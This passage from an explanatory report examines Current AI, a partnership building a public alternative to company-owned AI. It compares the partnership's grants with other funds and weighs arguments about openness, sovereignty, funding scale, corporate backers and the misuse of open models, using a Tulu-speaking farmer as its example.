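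The OpenAI Foundation has awarded much larger sums. It launched a first fund of $50 million in 2025, and in October 2026 it selected 163 nonprofits to share another $50 million, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Grants in the second round average about $307,000, less than half Current AI's average.

| | Current AI | Humanity AI | People-First AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
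| Announced | February 2025 | October 2025 | September 2025 |
| Grants to selected recipients | $3.2 million, June 2026 | $8 million, May 2026 | $50 million, October 2026, after a $50 million fund in 2025 |
| Money awaiting recipients | Not stated | $10 million, open call from September 2026 | Not stated |
| Where the recipients work | Kenya, Lebanon, Brazil | United States, for the open call | United States |
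| Main purpose | Open AI data, tools and products | Community influence over AI | Helping nonprofits explore AI |

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are easier to make quickly. They go to existing nonprofits in a single country and are unrestricted, so recipients decide how to spend the money and can use any company's AI tools, or none. Current AI has to work across several legal systems, and a grant for Indigenous data may require long talks about who will control the results. Current AI is also trying to build products as well as make grants.

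Humanity AI is closer to Current AI in outlook. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) asks for projects in education, work and culture in which the people affected set the goals. The projects can challenge AI as well as build it. Where a project relies on AI models, Humanity AI gives priority to open ones, so its grantees could come to use Apertus or tools that Current AI supports.

Current AI and Humanity AI share funders, including the MacArthur Foundation. Some of the same foundations got $8 million to recipients within seven months through Humanity AI, so slow foundations are unlikely to fully explain Current AI's pace. A better explanation is that Current AI had no permanent chief executive until Bdeir started in January 2026. It made its first grants five months later, about as quickly as Humanity AI, though they totalled less than half as much.

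## The case for a public alternative to company-owned AI, and the objections

Current AI's leaders have made two cases for it. In 2025 Tisné said that work on public-interest AI lacked data and coordination, which a shared fund could provide. In 2026 Bdeir argued that AI is too important to be closed off and controlled by a few companies, and that the public needs a complete alternative. Building that alternative would take much more money and technology than what Tisné described, so some objections are stronger against her case.

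India has more than 1,600 languages and dialects. Scroll.in's *Tulu, Bodo, Kashmiri* (2025) reports that in late 2025 ChatGPT supported just over a dozen Indian languages and Google's Gemini could chat in nine. A Tulu-speaking farmer on India's south-west coast who wanted advice about a sick crop could get an answer from ChatGPT if they also spoke Kannada, the dominant language in their state, but a farmer who spoke only Tulu probably could not.

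### Tisné's case for a shared fund

Tisné's first premise was that AI developers were "running out of road with data on the web", as he told Lomas in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*. The farmer's adviser would need recordings of Tulu speech and correctly labelled photographs of local crop diseases. The Digital Public Goods Alliance argues that big technology companies have no market reason to pay for such local, specialised datasets.

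The other premise was that existing efforts were fragmented. News Minimalist's *Google-backed Current AI partnership launches with $400 million for public interest initiatives*, a machine-written summary of Lomas's article, says that Current AI wanted to unify scattered efforts. That is weak evidence for what Tisné said, but Bdeir has since made the same point in Rest of World's *Open-source AI hardware could weaken Big Tech's grip on AI*, saying that plenty of interesting public-interest work exists and nobody is coordinating it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* also calls existing European initiatives fragmented, but it proposes a different remedy, a family of open models under democratic control.

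A shared fund could stop two foundations from paying for the same Tulu recordings. It could also become one more body in a crowded field. Lomas began her launch report with "Make room for yet another partnership on AI", and Current AI's African language grant may overlap with LINGUA Africa.

### Bdeir's case for openness

On the MIT Solve podcast, transcribed by Graham, Bdeir argued that technology governs every part of life, so it should reflect the experience of people everywhere. Most of them will never work for a Silicon Valley company, she said, so they need technology they can access from outside. At India's AI summit, she gave the example of her own family, who speak Arabic but message each other in English. According to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), she said Arabic voice recognition was so poor that correcting it took longer than anything else.

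Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, doubts that openness spreads power in this way. She told the AI Now Institute in an interview that open source arguably had a decentralising effect on ordinary software but has none on AI. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that a model's weights are "inert" until somebody adapts them to a language, builds an interface and pays for the computers to run them, which only a small elite can afford to do. The weights alone would therefore not help the Tulu farmer. The paper treats this as a reason for public institutions to step in. That supports Bdeir's conclusion, although the paper's argument weakens her premise.

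Bdeir also argues that AI exists because of decades of open-source work, and that closing it off now is wrong and will slow progress. This is mostly a claim about fairness. One answer, which is an inference and not a published criticism of her, is that many open-source licences expressly let companies build closed products. Developers may still feel cheated, but that doesn't show that public money would get the farmer better advice.

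Bdeir's last and most practical premise is that AI systems make mistakes, including in policing, immigration and war, and that outsiders cannot properly examine a closed system when it makes one. Her trouble with the Iftar flyer partly supports this. She could see the picture's faults without access to the model, but when she looked for the cause, she came away with only a theory. Outsiders can detect many faults in a closed system, but to find and repair the cause they often need the training data, which open weights alone do not provide.

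Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the summit, described a film there about a young tribal woman in the state of Jharkhand who labels images for an American firm. She refuses to mark a worm as a pest because she knows it eats only dying leaves, and her manager reprimands her. A model trained on the manager's label could tell farmers to kill a harmless or even helpful insect. If the dataset were open, somebody who knew the worm could find the label and correct it.

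An open model would not show how a police force or an army uses it. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, the AI researcher Abeba Birhane calls for public inventories of the AI that governments use, along with records of how they bought it and of their military contracts. Current AI could publish its whole stack without disclosing this information.

### From datasets to a full alternative

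At the launch, Tisné wanted datasets, open tools and small models for particular uses. A year later, Bdeir told the audience in India that the goal was a "completely vertically integrated" public stack, meaning one that covers every layer. By July 2026, Current AI was describing itself as "a global partnership building a public option for AI", as quoted in Willison's blog post *Open Source AI Gap Map* (2026).

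Hardware is the biggest addition, and Bdeir's reason for it is to avoid lock-in. In *Why AI hardware needs to be open*, she responded to OpenAI's purchase of the device company io by warning that a few people were again designing the future in secret. In India, she explained that lock-in begins when a company sells a device and lets start-ups build products for it. The start-ups come to depend on the device, and soon a whole stack rests on hardware that one company controls. She thinks the iPhone locked up innovation this way, while Linux, the open-source operating system, shows what people can do on an open platform. If the farmer's adviser ran only on one company's smart glasses, that company could raise the price or stop supporting Tulu.

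Current AI published a "Gap Map" of open-source AI in July 2026 to decide what to build next. It surveyed 24,626 projects and described 421 of them in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. The counts are only a rough guide to where money is needed, since one excellent dataset may be more useful than ten tools. Current AI deliberately left out comparisons with closed products, so the map may show a developer which parts of a Tulu adviser are missing, but not whether the finished adviser would be better than Gemini.

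### Resilience and sovereignty

Bdeir now talks to governments about sovereignty because the safety benefits of openness do not sell it on their own. "You have to sell the medicine with the sugar", she told Hanna. Governments worry that political decisions in the United States will affect the technology companies they rely on, so she pitches resilience to them. She said Current AI is helping to create this demand as well as responding to it.

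The worry has some basis. Surman (2026) writes in *Mozilla President* that governments and companies around the world were unnerved when the US government suspended access to Mythos, a powerful model made by the American company Anthropic. He also points to Canada's national AI strategy, which prioritizes open-source AI, and to the European Union's promise to support open alternatives throughout the stack. Surman is an ally of Current AI, because he runs Bdeir's former employer, which helped build Alpha Chat. But the policies he cites are evidence that governments' interest is more than a Current AI sales pitch.

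Open models provide only part of what "sovereignty" can mean. Singh defined full sovereignty as control over every layer, from energy and chips to applications, and conceded that India does not have it. In the short term, he would settle for the freedom to choose which chips to use and how to buy them. Bouverot, France's AI envoy, also defined sovereignty as having a choice, and said that even the United States cannot do everything alone. Open models help with this more modest aim because India could keep running a downloaded model on its own computers after a quarrel with the country that made it.

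Even the Suno Sutra device runs on an Nvidia processor. Its lead engineer, Andrew Tergis, said the software does not depend on that chip. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI and the myth* (2026) questions whether India can in practice overcome its dependence on American technology companies, and whether Indian language models and start-ups will do anything to reduce social inequality.

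National control may not help the farmer much either, because a ministry can neglect Tulu as easily as Google can. Bhashini's 22 languages appear to be the 22 listed in India's constitution, which do not include Tulu. Amitabh Nag, who runs Bhashini, wants to cover many more languages and said his team had recently digitised Bhili, a tribal language with no script of its own.

### The money is tiny next to industry spending

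Rahman's *Is Another AI Possible?* reports that private companies invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, against $5.3 billion of public spending. Current AI's $400 million in pledges is less than 0.4% of that year's private total. Lomas called such sums "small beer" at the launch, when Macron had just announced about $112 billion of private investment in France. The gap has since grown. Chandran's *Nations Priced Out of Big AI Are Building With Frugal Models* (2026) reported that by April 2026 American technology firms were competing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

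The backers replied in 2025 that they were not trying to buy computing power, so modest sums could still make a difference. Mike Kubzansky, head of the Omidyar Network, which includes the AI Collaborative, made a similar argument in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). He said philanthropy cannot compete on capital spending but can pay for neglected safeguards such as deepfake detectors and tools for auditing models. This answers the objection well for Tisné's version of Current AI. Bhashini says it handles about 15 million requests a day on 200 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, so a useful public language service need not cost billions.

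The reply works less well for a full alternative, and Bdeir has not been consistent about scale. In India she said that Current AI must match the dominant companies' financial scale and ambition to be "a real alternative". Yet she told Rest of World that the push for the biggest data centre and the largest model does not serve the entire world. She wanted small, portable AI for places with little or no connectivity.

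The two statements are compatible if she means that many partners should together build many small systems. Small systems could work well for the farmer, who may have no signal in the field, but they would not replace the most capable commercial models for a government laboratory. Rahman also argues that "scale is not destiny", citing community-run tribal internet networks and the Māori language tools of the New Zealand broadcaster Te Hiku Media. Both examples are encouraging for a Tulu project, but neither covers the whole stack.

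### Companies already give models away

The Next Web asks whether a nonprofit can out-build companies that give models away to win market share. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, cost an estimated $170 million, according to Rahman, so Current AI's total pledges would pay for only two such models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory with an annual budget of less than $3 million, has stopped trying to build the largest open models because better-funded groups already do.

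Local developers also use the free models without waiting for a public fund. Chandran describes start-ups and researchers outside Silicon Valley building small models on open-weight systems for people with fewer resources. A 27-year-old founder has started a company called TuluAI. On this view, the farmer needs a local developer with a free model, and Current AI should not pay for another model.

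Bdeir replies that Current AI builds where "nobody else is investing because it's not financially viable". Suno Sutra is an example. Its demonstration app translates the user's question into English, gets an answer from a language model and translates that answer back. A company's free model could supply the answer, but if the translation software cannot translate the Tulu name for a crop disease, even a very good model will answer the wrong question. Public money would therefore do more good if spent on Tulu speech and translation data than on another general model.

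A public body could also pool what people learn from using the system. *If open source is to win, it must go public* points out that when many groups run their own copies of an open model, users' questions and corrections stay scattered across those groups. For example, a farmer's correction about a pest would never reach the adviser in the next village.

A public alternative might also offer more control over data. Tisné said in India that the difficult part is balancing open-source software with stricter control over the data. He cited the Māori view, as he understands it, that any information about Māori culture is itself part of that culture. Singh thought the balance depends on the subject. Combined farm data that helps everyone decide what to sow should be shareable, whereas a patient may want to keep health records private. A Tulu project, for example, could publish district-wide counts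 of crop disease and let villages decide who may use their recorded knowledge of plants. Downloading a free model does not settle who may use the data, but a company or a cooperative could offer terms similar to those of a public project.

### Corporate funders

Google sells AI and is one of Current AI's core partners. Birhane warns that even good, representative data can bring companies massive benefits and the public none. She does not name Current AI, but her warning could apply to it. If Current AI paid for an open Tulu dataset and Google used it to train Gemini, the farmer would get a good adviser and Google would get a new customer, but the public alternative would lose its main advantage. Tisné could count that as a success for shared data, but it would be a setback for Bdeir's public option.

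A subtler worry, also an inference, is that Current AI might avoid grants that would hurt a funder. There is no evidence that Google has influenced any grant, and it had no seat on the Interim Committee. Current AI's founding funders include both Google and an arm of the Omidyar Network, which also has interests in this market. The Omidyar Network took an ownership stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated aim of maintaining the company's ethical commitments, and has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Having a founding funder tied to a backer of those lawsuits makes simple capture by Google less likely.

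Bdeir comes closest to answering this objection when she says she has "no doubt" that Current AI needs government, philanthropy and companies together. That explains why she accepts corporate money, but not how she would handle a conflict of interest.

Birhane rejects the idea that the public interest means giving people more AI. She would instead spend the money on independent audits, investigative journalism, data workers' unions and tools that help people resist AI. However, she also supports Māori language technology and the collection of neglected public data on climate and pollution. She might well back a Tulu adviser if the farmers ran it themselves and somebody independent tested its advice.

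### Misuse and irreversible release

The Centre for Future Generations warns that users can strip the safety guardrails from an open-weight model and that its maker cannot recall it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness is neither all-or-nothing nor inherently good or evil. To limit the problem, they propose that the law treat a system's components separately. A developer could, for instance, release the Tulu recordings and translation software freely while restricting a more dangerous component.

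The danger from a small crop-advice model is mostly bad advice, such as the wrong dose of pesticide, whereas a general model could help someone plan a cyberattack. A further inference is that the misuse objection has grown stronger as Current AI's aim has widened, because a full alternative to company-owned AI would eventually need highly capable models.

In its launch release, Current AI (2025) listed trust and safety, along with AI auditing, among its priorities, and Tisné told Kahn that small models are easier to deploy safely. Its allies make stronger claims. Mitchell Baker of the Mozilla Foundation called openness "essential" to AI safety, as Computer Weekly reported, and Surman argues that AI can be safe when it is open, because anyone can look inside it.

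These arguments mainly concern accidental faults, which outsiders can help to find. They are less convincing about deliberate misuse, because an attacker can study an open model too. Neither the launch release nor Bdeir's interviews explain when a model would be too dangerous to release. Current AI grades the products listed on its Gap Map for openness, capability and adoption, but not for safety. Alpha Chat includes safety tools, but anyone can download its underlying model, Apertus, and run it without those tools.
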